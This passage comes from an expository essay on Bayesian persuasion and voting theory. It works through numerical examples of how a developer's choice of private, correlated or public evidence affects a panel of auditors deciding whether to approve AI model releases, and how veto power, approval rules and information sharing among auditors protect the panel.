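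Suppose A sees "approve" under the correlated signal. If the model is safe, B and C have also seen "approve", and the panel will approve regardless of A's vote. If the model is unsafe, exactly one of B and C has seen "approve", and A's vote decides the outcome. A's vote therefore matters only when the model is unsafe, so A should vote to reject, although its posterior is one half. If B and C keep following their messages, A can prevent 300 of the panel's 450 mistakes by always rejecting, which raises everyone's payoff from 0.55 to 0.85.

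Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) named this problem in *The Swing Voter's Curse*. They studied two-candidate elections in which some voters are unsure of a fact that affects everyone, and found that less informed voters who are otherwise indifferent strictly prefer to abstain, even when voting is no burden. On the auditors' panel, abstaining has the same effect as rejecting, because the rule counts only approvals.

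The independent signal has the same flaw. When a model is safe, all three auditors see "approve" and nobody is pivotal, so a pivotal vote again indicates an unsafe model. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, studied independent private messages with strategic voters and found that the sender does no better with them than with public ones, and may do worse. For example, a drug company would weakly prefer running a series of tests in front of all the scientists on an approval board to running a separate test for each group. Wang also gives a condition on the receivers' standards under which private messages leave them at least as well off as public ones do, and auditors with identical standards meet it. Much of the danger to a panel therefore comes from deliberate correlation between the messages.

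The evidence on whether real voters avoid the curse is mixed. In the experiment reported in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), voters acted as if they were aware of it and adjusted their votes, though not by as much as the theory predicts. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) lists a number of experiments in which people voted sincerely. Auditors may have a particular reason to vote sincerely, because an assessor normally has to report what its own evidence supports. It would struggle to defend rejecting a model after a favourable result on the ground that its vote could matter only if the model was unsafe.

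### A signal that survives strategic voting

Kerman and colleagues then ask what the developer can achieve if sincere voting must also be a Nash equilibrium, given the message each auditor has seen.

An auditor that sees "approve" is pivotal when exactly k auditors, including itself, have seen that message. Its sincere vote to approve is right in those cases only if they include at least as many safe models as unsafe ones. The correlated signal to three auditors fails this condition because exactly two auditors see "approve" for 450 unsafe models and no safe ones.

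The developer can correct this in two ways. With five auditors, of whom three must approve, the first is to make votes pivotal for safe models too, by sending exactly three "approve" messages for every safe model and for 3/7 of unsafe ones. A pivotal vote is then equally likely to concern a safe or an unsafe model, so following the message is a best response. But the panel now approves only 300 unsafe models per thousand, the same number as with a public signal, so the developer gains nothing from private messages.

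The other way is to persuade one more auditor than necessary. The developer sends "approve" to all five auditors when the model is safe, and to four or none when it is unsafe. If four or five auditors vote to approve and one changes its vote, at least three approvals remain and the panel still approves. No single vote can ever change the outcome, so no auditor can gain by departing from a sincere vote.

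Kerman and colleagues prove that this second method is the developer's best when sincere voting has to be an equilibrium and the rule is not unanimity. Each wrongful approval now uses up k + 1 wrongful votes instead of k, so the auditors' payoff, which the paper again leaves implicit, is

panel's chance of being right = 1 − pn/(k + 1)

This formula holds for p up to (k + 1)/(n + k + 1). For p between that value and one half, the panel approves everything and is right with probability p.

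The table applies the running prior of 0.3 to the five auditors.

| Signal to five auditors, three approvals required | Unsafe models approved, per 1,000 models | Panel approves | Panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| Best public signal | 300 | 60% | 0.70 |
| Three persuaded, auditors vote sincerely | 500 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Four persuaded, sincere voting is an equilibrium | 375 | 67.5% | 0.625 |

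The equilibrium requirement reduces the developer's approvals by 125 per thousand models and reverses part of the auditors' loss, but all five auditors' payoffs remain below 0.70. No auditor can recover the rest alone. If A ignores its messages and always rejects, the panel still approves the same models. On the panel of three, by contrast, A could raise every auditor's payoff by ignoring the "approve" message.

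The second formula gives a result below 1 − p only if k is at most n − 2, so sincere voting does not harm the three-auditor panel that requires two approvals. Persuading one more auditor than necessary there means persuading all three, which is the public signal, and everyone's payoff returns to 0.70. The smallest panels on which sincere voting can be an equilibrium and still harm everyone have three auditors with one required approval (payoff 0.55) or four auditors with two required approvals (payoff 0.60).

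When a panel decides by simple majority, adding members makes the correlated signals more harmful and independent messages more helpful. The table gives the panel's chance of being right at a prior of 0.3. The independent messages use the 3/7 signal, and the auditors follow them sincerely.

| Auditors and required approvals | Independent messages | Correlated, k persuaded | Correlated, k + 1 persuaded |
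|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 9 and 5 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 101 and 51 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

With independent messages, a large panel rarely approves an unsafe model, because fewer than half its members see "approve". A developer that correlates the messages can ensure that a bare majority sees "approve" whenever it wants an approval. Kerman and colleagues also show that the developer's loss from having to persuade one extra auditor disappears as the panel grows. Both correlated columns therefore approach 0.40, and having to allow for strategic voting makes little difference to the developer in a large panel.

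### What happens if auditors sometimes vote by mistake

The equilibrium on the five-auditor panel depends on nobody ever being pivotal, which is a weak basis for it. *A concept of sincerity for combinatorial voting* (De Sinopoli and Meroni, 2017) calls it a basic problem of voting theory that every set of strategies in which nobody is pivotal is a Nash equilibrium, however foolish the votes. If all five auditors voted to approve every model without looking at evidence, no single auditor could change the outcome, so this would be an equilibrium even though the panel would be right 30% of the time. *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2023), the published version of the voting paper, notes that the sender's best equilibrium is of this kind, because everyone votes for the outcome the sender wants whatever message they receive. It sets this equilibrium aside as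 unappealing and concentrates on sincere voting.

One way to test such equilibria is to assume that each auditor independently casts the opposite of its intended vote 1% of the time, so that every vote has some chance of being pivotal. This eliminates the equilibrium in which everyone approves without evidence. In that equilibrium, an auditor learns nothing about the model from being pivotal. The model is still only 30% likely to be safe, so each auditor would do better to reject.

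The test also eliminates the equilibrium in which the developer persuades four of the five auditors. Kerman and colleagues do not include voting errors, so the calculation below extends their example. Suppose A has seen "approve". A's vote is pivotal if exactly two of the other four auditors vote to approve.

If the model is safe, all four others have seen "approve", so two of them must make a mistake. With an error rate of e, the probability is

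6e²(1 − e)², or 0.06% when e is 1%.

If the model is unsafe, three of the others have seen "approve" and one has seen "reject". A single mistake among the three is now enough. Including the rare case in which two of the three and the fourth auditor all make mistakes, the probability is

3e(1 − e)³ + 3e³(1 − e), or 2.9% when e is 1%.

Before considering whether its vote is pivotal, A thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Given that the vote is pivotal, the model is therefore about 98% likely to be unsafe, and A should reject. The swing voter's curse returns at any error rate between 0 and 50%, because A's vote is always more likely to be pivotal when the model is unsafe than when it is safe. Even very rare mistakes make sincere voting irrational under this signal.

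This does not protect the auditors, because the developer can restore the equilibrium by changing the signal slightly. Of every 1,000 models, 300 are safe, and for 15 of these the developer sends "approve" to only three auditors, chosen at random, instead of all five. Votes on these 15 models are usually pivotal even when no auditor makes a mistake. The developer also reduces the share of unsafe models for which four auditors see "approve" from 53.6% to 52.5%, so that each auditor's posterior after "approve" stays at one half.

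Per 1,000 models, an auditor that sees "approve" is now pivotal for about 8.8 safe models and 8.6 unsafe ones, so it should approve. An auditor that sees "reject" is pivotal much less often, for about 0.17 safe models and 0.24 unsafe ones, so it should reject. Sincere voting is now strictly better than the alternative after either message, and the equilibrium no longer relies on votes that cannot change the outcome.

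The panel approves about 367 unsafe models per thousand instead of 375, and each auditor's payoff is 0.632 instead of 0.625. As the error rate falls, the developer needs to treat fewer safe models this way, about 5% of them at an error rate of 1% and 0.5% at 0.1%. Small errors can therefore break the original signal, but the developer can still cause nearly the same loss by changing the signal slightly.

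### Better and worse equilibria

Sincere voting keeps the panel's payoff from falling below 0.63 in this example. A purely strategic auditor considers only the cases in which its vote is pivotal, so it may vote to approve a model that it believes is probably unsafe, and the developer can exploit this.

With the error rate still at 1%, suppose the developer sends exactly three "approve" messages for 10% of safe models and five for the rest. It sends two "approve" messages for one in a thousand unsafe models and four for the rest. An auditor that sees "approve" then thinks the model is only 34% likely to be safe. But when its vote is pivotal, the model is slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe, because many of the pivotal votes come from safe models with exactly three "approve" messages. If the others follow their messages, it should follow its own. The panel then approves nearly every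 model and is right about 30% of the time.

Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, prove a related result for large majority elections. The voters in their model have different private preferences and some private information. Even so, a persuader can achieve any outcome it wants in each state, in some equilibrium, by giving them additional information.

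The words "in some equilibrium" matter because the same signal can also have equilibria that are much better for the auditors. Since all the auditors have the same payoff, the combination of voting strategies with the highest payoff must be an equilibrium. If one auditor could gain by changing its strategy, everyone would gain, and the combination would not have been the best. McLennan uses this property of common-interest games to argue that jury theorems for sincere voters automatically have versions for strategic voters. It also means that, whatever the developer's signal, strategic auditors have some equilibrium with a payoff of at least 0.70, because they can always reject.

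They can often do better than that. Under the original signal, which persuades four auditors out of five, the panel could agree beforehand that A and B will always reject while C, D and E follow their messages. The panel then approves only when C, D and E all see "approve", which happens for all 300 safe models and 150 unsafe ones, so everyone's payoff rises from 0.625 to 0.85. Nobody has a reason to break the agreement. When C's vote is pivotal after "approve", the model is safe with probability 2/3, and when A's vote is pivotal after "approve", the model is certainly unsafe. Because the members share the same payoff, they don't need anyone to enforce their agreement, unlike the two regulators who agreed to reject in the earlier example.

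The agreement works less well if the developer learns of it before choosing its signal. The developer then effectively faces a three-member panel with a unanimity rule, and does best by showing C, D and E the same 3/7 signal. Every member's payoff falls back to 0.70, the same as with no evidence but still above the 0.625 they get by voting sincerely.

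## What changes when the auditors disagree or the approval rule differs?

When auditors disagree, a developer can use a single public report to make all of them worse off, which it could not do if the auditors were identical. Only an auditor that others can outvote can be harmed this way, so the power to veto a release protects an auditor.

### A public report that splits the panel

In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a politician who wants a group to approve a proposal and can first run a public experiment on it. The proposal passes if at least k of the n voters approve. Everyone sees the result, so the voters always agree on how likely each state is, although they may value the proposal differently. A voter therefore learns nothing about the state from being pivotal, and the swing voter's curse does not arise. Each voter chooses the option with the higher expected payoff.

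Their first example has three voters and three equally likely states. Suppose auditors A, B and C each represent a different country, and releasing a new model would benefit one country and harm the other two. The table gives each auditor's payoff from approval, with rejection counted as 0.

| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

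With no evidence, each auditor expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 from approval, so they all reject and get 0. If the developer revealed the state, two of the three would reject, and everyone would again get 0.

The developer instead publicly names one country that will not benefit. If it names C's country, states a and b are equally likely, so A and B each expect (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05 from approval and outvote C. Naming A's or B's country creates a different majority in the same way, so the panel always approves.

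Each auditor's expected payoff is now −0.3. An auditor has a two-thirds chance of being in the majority, where it gains 0.05 on average, and otherwise it loses 1. All three auditors saw the same accurate report and voted in their own interest.

Alonso and Câmara prove that when approval requires k votes, short of unanimity, at most k − 1 voters can gain from the politician's best experiment. If k voters gained, the politician could make the experiment slightly less informative, keep those k votes and win approval more often. Under simple majority rule, most voters therefore gain nothing. They strictly lose if the politician's best experiment has to use different results to win over different majorities.

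A developer can do this only if there are at least three states. If a model is either safe or unsafe, the auditors differ only in the posterior they require for approval. Suppose the panel needs two approvals and its members require posteriors of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.75. The developer publishes the 3/7 signal, which is just good enough for the middle auditor. That auditor breaks even and the lenient one gains. The strict one counts a wrongful approval three times as heavily as a good one, so it gains 300 points per thousand models and loses 900. Under majority rule, a public report about two states can therefore harm a minority of strict auditors but not a majority.

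### Why auditors may prefer a stricter rule

Most auditors can lose even when their interests are not opposed. Alonso and Câmara use a diagram to show this for voters who would all make the same decision if they knew the state. The following example, with invented numbers, gives the same result.

Of 1,000 models, 300 are safe, 200 have a minor fault and 500 have a serious fault. Every auditor gains 1 point when the panel approves a safe model, and no auditor would approve a model it knew to be faulty. The auditors differ in how many points they lose when the panel approves a faulty one.

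| Auditor | Loss from a minor fault | Loss from a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose two approvals are enough. C is the easiest to persuade, so the developer needs C and either A or B. A is fairly tolerant of minor faults, and the developer wins A's vote by giving the same public result to 200 safe models and all 200 models with minor faults. It wins B's vote by giving another result to the remaining 100 safe models and 40 models with serious faults. A and B each break even on the models they vote for. A loses 100 points on the models that B and C approve, and B loses 200 points on the models that A and C approve.

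The next table shows the outcome under each rule when the developer chooses its best public signal. The last three columns give each auditor's total points compared with no disclosure.

| Approvals required | Models approved | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 700 | −900 | −600 | 0 |
| Two | 540 | −100 | −200 | +160 |
| Three | 450 | +150 | 0 | +225 |

All three auditors do better each time the rule becomes stricter. Under a stricter rule, each auditor has less power to push an approval through, but the developer has to provide better evidence. Alonso and Câmara prove that every voter weakly prefers a stricter rule when the voters rank the states in the same order and would agree on the decision if they knew the state.

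Voters who agree only on how to rank the states may disagree about the best approval rule. Even so, if a majority would reject the proposal without evidence, a majority weakly prefers any supermajority rule to simple majority. If a majority would approve it without evidence, that majority may do worse under unanimity because approval can become too rare.

A panel could instead threaten to reject every model unless the developer disclosed everything, but a voting rule is easier to enforce. Alonso and Câmara point out that the panel would have trouble carrying out this threat. After a very informative but incomplete report, a majority might well prefer to approve the model, and the minority would struggle to prove in court that the report was not informative enough.

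### What a veto protects

An auditor with a veto has the same guarantee as a lone auditor because it can always force a rejection, which is also the outcome when nobody has any evidence. Without a veto, it loses this guarantee because the others can approve a model over its objection.

Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, study who gains when every voter has a veto. In their model, each voter cares about a different aspect of a project, as when one regulator is responsible for privacy and another for cybersecurity, and the aspects may be correlated. Under the sender's best signal, the most demanding voters are indifferent between approving and rejecting, and only the more lenient ones can gain. Leaving a demanding voter with a surplus hurts the sender more than leaving a lenient voter with one, so the sender gives demanding voters only as much evidence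 as they need to approve.

If all the voters care about the same fact, only the strictest one is indifferent between approving and rejecting when the signal is "approve". Suppose a release needs the approval of both the auditor from the running example and a stricter one that approves only at a posterior of at least 0.75. The developer can then send "approve" for only 1/7 of unsafe models, so the panel approves 300 safe models and 100 unsafe ones per thousand. This leaves the strict auditor no better off than with no signal, but its presence on the panel raises the share of models the lenient auditor judges correctly from 70% to 90%.

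Bardhi and Guo also show that under unanimity it makes no difference whether messages are public or private. A voter's approval matters only if everyone else approves, so each voter already decides as if the others had received favourable messages. For the same reason, voting at the same time or in turn makes no difference.

Bardhi and Guo consider a sender who must base each voter's evidence only on that voter's own aspect of the project. If there are at least three voters and the aspects are moderately correlated, the sender may fully reveal the strictest voters' aspects to them. Their approval then reassures the most lenient voters, who approve regardless of their own evidence. Limiting each voter's evidence to their own aspect leaves the strictest voters at least as well off as they would be without the limit, while the others may gain or lose.

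### Private messages when nobody has a veto

Under any rule short of unanimity, Bardhi and Guo's sender can make approval almost certain by sending private messages that draw on every aspect of the project, even if every voter would reject the project without evidence. All the voters then lose, because their payoffs are almost the same as if they had approved blindly.

Their simplest case has two voters and requires one approval. The sender nearly always recommends approval to both, and then neither vote can change the outcome. Occasionally it recommends approval to only one, much more often when both aspects of the project are good. A vote is therefore more likely to matter when approval is right, as it was for the five identical auditors who approved nearly every model, so strategic voters follow the recommendation.

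A public signal may achieve nothing in such cases. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) describes a majority election with seven voters in which the sender's candidate is certain to win with private messages but cannot win with any public signal.

Restricting each voter's evidence to its own aspect helps here too. Bardhi and Guo prove that approval is then no longer certain and that every voter does better than under unrestricted private messages. Limiting each regulator to evidence within its own remit could therefore protect a panel without giving anyone a veto.

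### When approving has a personal cost

Near-certain approval depends on auditors losing nothing by the act of voting for it. An auditor whose vote almost never changes the outcome can approve safely, unless signing an approval might itself expose it to harm such as blame or legal liability. In *Pivotal persuasion*, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) study majority votes in which each voter personally loses something by voting for the sender's proposal, and some lose more than others. The sender wins approval more often with private messages than with public ones. Voters who lose less are more likely than those who lose more to support the proposal when it is the wrong choice.

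In a simplified version, a panel of three auditors approves a model if at least two vote for it. Each auditor gains 1 point if the panel approves a safe model and 0 if it approves an unsafe one. A loses 1/3 of a point when it votes to approve, and B and C each lose 1/2 when they do. If A decided alone, it would approve when the posterior probability that the model is safe is at least 1/3. B or C would approve alone when it is at least 1/2. With a prior of 0.3, none would approve without persuasion.

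The best public signal has to persuade A and one of the others, so it is the 3/7 signal, which wins 600 approvals per thousand models. With private messages, the developer can win 700:

| Who sees "approve" | Safe models | Unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 200 |
| A and C | 100 | 200 |
| B and C | 100 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 300 |

Every approving vote is pivotal, meaning the model would be rejected without it. A third of A's approving votes go to safe models, compared with half of B's and half of C's, so for each auditor the benefit of approving safe models just offsets the harm of approving unsafe ones. The developer uses A for all 400 wrongful approvals because A accepts the lowest share of safe models among those it approves.

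It could not get all 1,000 models approved. That would take at least 2,000 approving votes, which would lose the auditors at least 667 points. An auditor will accept its share of that loss only if enough of its votes are decisive in getting safe models approved. Each of the 300 safe models can supply at most two decisive votes, so the auditors can gain at most 600 points in total, which is less than they would lose. The same argument holds whenever every auditor loses more points per approving vote than the prior probability that a model is safe. Chan and colleagues similarly find in their model that approval cannot be certain if no voter would approve alone without persuasion.

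In the simplified version, no auditor does worse than it would without disclosure, because it can always withhold its vote and the others' approvals never hurt it. The 400 unsafe models harm people outside the panel. If unsafe releases also harmed the auditors, withholding a vote would no longer protect them.

An earlier paper, *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), has no voting costs, and its voters have different standards. It limits the sender by requiring that any set of messages that persuades additional voters also be stronger evidence for the proposal. Approval then cannot be certain if every voter needs persuading. Without this requirement, the sender can again bring the approval rate as close to 100% as it likes. The limit on the developer therefore depends on voting costs or restricted messages, since different standards alone do not prevent near-certain approval.

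### From large electorates to small panels

When the voters in a large majority election have some private information, as Heese and Lauermann assume, the outcome without a sender is almost always the one they would choose if they knew the state. An additional public signal shifts the belief that all the voters start from, but their votes still combine enough private information to reach that outcome. Independent private messages do not change the outcome either, so a sender who wants a different one has to correlate the messages.

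To make the electorate choose wrongly in every state, the sender usually gives everyone a correct message. Occasionally, it instead gives nearly everyone an uninformative message and a few voters a wrong one. A vote matters only if the election is close, and in Heese and Lauermann's equilibrium, a close election means that most voters probably received the uninformative message. A voter with an informative message therefore treats it as one of the few wrong ones and votes against it. Since everyone usually receives a correct message, most voters usually choose the wrong option.

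The same signal also has an equilibrium in which a large electorate chooses correctly, but Heese and Lauermann give reasons to take the bad equilibrium seriously. For example, voters with informative messages behave almost as they do in the bad equilibrium even if they expect the others to vote sincerely. In one numerical example with 199 voters, the sender gets its preferred outcome more than 99% of the time, even though each voter has a 40% chance of being a sincere type who ignores pivotality.

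The theorem is about very large electorates, but Heese and Lauermann also give an example with 11 voters in which the sender gets its preferred option at least 93% of the time. On a panel of three to ten auditors, public and independent evidence can matter, but a few auditors who depend on the developer for their information cannot correct a biased report by pooling what they know.

Heese and Lauermann describe a simpler way to correlate messages, which can also produce almost any outcome on a small panel if the developer knows the auditors' preferences. With three identical auditors and two required approvals, the developer sends all three the wrong recommendation in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, it sends two auditors the right recommendation and the third the wrong one. If the other two auditors follow their recommendations, an auditor's vote decides the outcome only when those two received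 different ones. In that case the auditor's own recommendation is right, so the auditor should follow it. The panel is then right only 1% of the time. If each auditor cast the wrong vote by mistake 1% of the time, the developer would have to use the two-to-one split in about 7% of cases, and the panel would be right about 7% of the time.

Real auditors are unlikely to behave as this equilibrium requires. An auditor would have to approve a model it was almost sure was unsafe, reasoning that its vote could matter only if the model was safe. The losses calculated earlier for sincere auditors are a better guide to what a developer could achieve in practice.

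### Unequal votes

Kerman and Tenev study panels whose members share the same preferences but have unequal numbers of votes. They prove that, when members vote sincerely, a public signal is the sender's best choice if and only if someone has a veto. An auditor with a veto belongs to every winning group, so every wrongful approval needs that auditor's wrongful vote. The developer therefore cannot spread wrongful votes over different groups of auditors to get more approvals than that auditor alone would give.

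The table applies the running prior of 0.3 to four of their examples. In each, the auditors hold seven votes in total and a release needs four. The auditors vote sincerely, and the developer uses its best private signal.

| Votes held by each auditor | Panel approves | Panel is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 82.5% | 0.475 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | 75% | 0.55 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 0.70 |

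Only the auditor with four votes has a veto, and only that auditor's panel avoids a loss. Otherwise, dividing votes more equally does not consistently increase or reduce harm. Moving one vote from the largest holder to another auditor changes 4, 1, 1, 1 to 3, 2, 1, 1 and makes the panel worse. Dividing the votes still more equally, as 2, 2, 2, 1, makes it better, because the last auditor's single vote can no longer affect any decision and the developer has fewer groups of auditors to choose from.

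Kerman and Tenev apply their theorem to the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can veto substantive resolutions but not procedural ones. A lobbyist would gain nothing by approaching members privately before a substantive vote, but might gain something by doing so before a procedural one. A veto also makes public signals the sender's best choice when voters are strategic, although with such voters a public signal can sometimes be best even without a veto.

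In these examples, one auditor's veto protects the whole panel because all the members want the same thing, but it would not protect a member with a stricter standard. If the auditor with four votes approves at a posterior of 0.5 and another would approve only at 0.75, the developer needs to persuade only the first, and the stricter auditor bears the loss.

### Who can lose under each rule

The table compares each auditor's expected payoff with their payoff under no disclosure, assuming that the panel would reject without evidence and that approving an unsafe model harms every auditor.

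| Approval rule | Signal | Who can be worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Public or private | Nobody, if each auditor uses its veto in its own interest |
| Not unanimous, two states, same standard | Public | Nobody |
| Not unanimous, two states, different standards | Public | Auditors stricter than the last one the developer needs |
| Not unanimous, three or more states | Public | Possibly everyone; at most k − 1 auditors gain |
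| Not unanimous, nobody has a veto | Private, correlated | Possibly everyone, even if all the auditors agree |
| One auditor has a veto | Public or private | Not the veto holder, but possibly colleagues with stricter standards |
| Majority vote in a large electorate with its own information | Additional public or independent messages | Nobody, because the outcome does not change |
| Majority vote in a large electorate with its own information | Additional correlated private messages | Possibly everyone, in some equilibria |

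## Does it help if the auditors compare what they were told?

Comparing results helps the auditors a great deal if the developer does not expect it. If the developer does expect it, auditors who pool all their results avoid the loss but do no better than if the developer had disclosed nothing. Partial sharing is less reliable, because auditors on a large panel can exchange results with several colleagues and still lose as much as if they had exchanged nothing.

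### When the developer does not expect it

The panel has three auditors, A, B and C, and two must approve. They vote sincerely, and the developer uses the correlated signal that lowers each auditor's payoff to 0.55. Out of 1,000 models, 300 are safe, and all three auditors see "approve" for those. Each pair of auditors sees "approve" for a different set of 150 unsafe models, while the third sees "reject". No auditor sees "approve" for the remaining 250 unsafe models.

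If all three auditors pool their messages before voting, they see three "approve" messages for every safe model and either two or none for every unsafe one. They can therefore always tell whether the model is safe, so the panel is always right and each auditor's payoff is 1.00.

Now suppose that only A and B compare messages. For 300 unsafe models their messages differ, so they know that the model is unsafe and both reject it. When both have seen "approve", the model is one of 300 safe ones or 150 unsafe ones. It is therefore safe with probability 2/3, and both approve it. C has seen "reject" for those 150 unsafe models and knows that they are unsafe, but A and B outvote C. The panel makes 150 mistakes and is right with probability 0.85.

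If B tells A what it saw and A tells B nothing, the panel avoids only the 150 mistakes that A and C would have made together. Its chance of being right is then 0.70.

The auditors can get these gains without exchanging documents. A sincere auditor's vote reveals what that auditor was told, so a provisional vote would be enough. Every safe model would get three votes and every wrongly approved model would get two, so a panel that discussed each split vote before deciding would catch all 450 mistakes.

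Larger panels need more sharing. The five-auditor column below uses the signal that persuades four auditors when three approvals are required.

| Auditors who pool their messages | Panel of three is right | Panel of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| Two | 0.85 | 0.625 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Four | – | 0.925 |
| Five | – | 1.00 |

Two auditors on the panel of five gain nothing by comparing what they were told. If either has seen "reject", both vote against the model, but the other three have all seen "approve" and can pass it without them.

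### When the developer expects it

If the developer knows that all three auditors will pool their messages, it gains nothing by sending them privately, because every auditor will end up with the same information. It then uses the best public signal, which wins approval 60% of the time, and each auditor's payoff returns to 0.70.

On this panel, the developer has to fall back to the 60% limit even if it expects only B to tell A what it saw. Every approval needs a vote from A or B, so each approved model is either one that B votes to approve or one that A votes to approve and B doesn't. At least half the models in each of these two groups must be safe, or the auditor would have rejected them. There are only 300 safe models, so the two groups together contain at most 300 unsafe ones. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, find the same limit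 when one or two pairs on a three-member panel see each other's messages.

If the developer foresees how the auditors will share what they were told, the panel's chance of being right cannot exceed 0.70. That chance is at most 1.30 minus the approval rate, and the developer can always get 60% approval with a public signal, which sharing does not affect. The auditors can beat 0.70 only by sharing in a way the developer did not foresee, and they are unlikely to manage that more than once or twice.

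If the auditors share only occasionally, some of the harm remains. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that all three auditors will pool their messages. The correlated signal then wins approval 66% of the time on average (75% without pooling and 30% with it), compared with 60% for the public signal. The auditors' expected payoff is 0.64. If the developer must choose between these two signals, it switches to the public one only when the chance of pooling exceeds one third.

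The panel's loss therefore depends on the messages staying confidential. The two regulators and the three auditors from different countries lost from a public report. Comparing messages could not have helped them, because they all already had the same evidence.

### Sharing with only some colleagues

On a large panel, each auditor may talk to only a few others. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Pitfalls of Information Spillovers in Persuasion*, model this as a network where each receiver sees its own message and those of its direct contacts. The sender knows the network, and the receivers act sincerely. The sender's success rate always lies between the rates for public and fully private messages, but it does not fall steadily as the receivers add links.

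The main example in Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi's paper is a company that needs five of nine clients to buy its product. The next table adapts it to a developer that needs approval from five of nine auditors, with the running prior of 0.3. It also includes some of the paper's other networks. For each network, the developer uses its best signal.

| Who sees whose messages | Links | Panel approves | Panel is right |
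|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 0 | 84% | 0.46 |
| Four pairs, and one auditor alone | 4 | 80% | 0.50 |
| One coordinator linked to the other eight | 8 | 78% | 0.52 |
| Three separate teams of three | 9 | 75% | 0.55 |
| A circle, each auditor linked to two neighbours | 9 | 84% | 0.46 |
| Three teams, with counterparts in different teams also linked | 18 | 84% | 0.46 |
| Everyone shares with everyone | 36 | 60% | 0.70 |

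Pairs and teams give some protection because auditors who see the same messages always vote alike. With three teams of three, the developer needs the votes of two whole teams, so it faces the same problem as with the original panel of three.

A circle has as many links as the three teams but gives no protection. For each of 540 unsafe models, the developer sends "reject" to two neighbouring auditors and "approve" to the other seven. The two who saw "reject" and the auditor on each side of them now know that the model is unsafe. The other five have seen three "approve" messages each, and they approve the model. Each auditor still approves 300 safe models and 300 unsafe ones, so it has no reason to reject a model when it and its neighbours have all seen "approve".

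The three teams do worse if their members start sharing messages across teams. Suppose each team consists of a lawyer, an engineer and a biologist, and each specialist shares messages with their counterparts in the other teams. The number of links doubles, but the panel's chance of being right falls from 0.55 to 0.46. The teams had limited the developer by voting as blocs, and the new links give members of the same team different information again. Kerman and colleagues prove that when approval needs more than half the votes but not all of them, there is always a way to add links to separate groups of equal size that lets the sender do as well as it could with private messages.

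A coordinator that sees every message does not help much either, because it has only one vote. Kerman and Tenev show that the sender can ignore such a receiver and persuade enough of the others. *Bayesian Persuasion in Networks* generalises this to a sender that divides the network into separate parts by never targeting certain receivers.

The developer may know less about the auditors' contacts than these results assume. In Liporace (2021), *Persuasion in Networks*, the sender knows how many contacts receivers tend to have but not who those contacts are. Strategies that exploit the network do worse than a public signal if all the receivers have the same prior, but they can be worthwhile if the priors differ.

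These results also assume that nobody passes on what a contact has said. *Games with information constraints* (Galperti and Perego, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which a message travels along every path in the network. If the nine auditors in the circle forwarded everything they heard, each would soon have all nine messages, and a developer that expected this could do no better than with a public signal. The coordinator could likewise protect the panel by circulating what it received. Forwarding therefore matters more than the number of contacts each auditor has.

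### Reports that reach several auditors

Auditors may also have information in common because the developer sends some reports to more than one of them. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues model this in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) as a set of channels, each of which reaches some of the receivers. One receiver "information-dominates" another if it sees every channel the other sees.

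Their main theorem compares two arrangements of channels. The first is at least as good for the sender, whatever the prior and payoffs, if and only if every dominating pair in the first is also a dominating pair in the second. So if no receiver dominates another, the sender does as well as with fully private messages.

The proof borrows a method from cryptography. Suppose the developer issues three reports. A reads reports 1 and 2, B reads 2 and 3, and C reads 3 and 1, so each pair of auditors shares a report. To send A a private message, the developer tosses a coin, with heads for "approve" and tails for "reject", and prints the result in report 1. In report 2 it prints "correct" if the coin matches the message it wants to send and "incorrect" if not. A reads both reports and can work out the message. B sees only "correct" or "incorrect" and C sees only the coin toss, so neither can work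 out the message alone. The developer can send B and C private messages in the same way, and the panel's payoff is 0.55 again.

This takes surprisingly few reports. Five are enough to send private messages to ten auditors if each auditor reads a different two of them.

Auditors would probably object to coin tosses in a safety report, but a table of coded results with the key in a separate document might look normal. The theorem is best read as a limit on what overlapping reports can guarantee. The circle is more worrying in practice, because the developer needs only plain "approve" and "reject" messages to exploit it.

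A developer has less freedom when some auditors dominate others, as when a senior regulator sees everything its junior colleagues see. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) gives an example in which the prior is 1/2 and the developer needs two approvals. Auditor A approves at a posterior of 1/2, and B and C approve at 2/3.

| Who sees what | Panel approves | Effect on B and C, in points per 1,000 models |
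|---|---|---|
| Each sees only its own message | 100% | −500 |
| A also sees B's and C's messages | 83% | −167 |
| A sees everything, and B also sees C's message | 75% | 0 |

The last column shows the change in score relative to no disclosure, with 1 point for approving a safe model and −2 for approving an unsafe one. A single overseer removes two thirds of the stricter auditors' loss, and a full chain of command removes all of it because the developer can then do no better than it would with a public signal.

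### Leaks the developer cannot predict

So far the developer has known which messages each auditor sees. In *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024) study how much a sender can still achieve if its private messages may leak and it does not know which ones. In the stricter version of their model, a receiver that gets a favourable recommendation must still want to follow it after seeing any L of the other receivers' messages.

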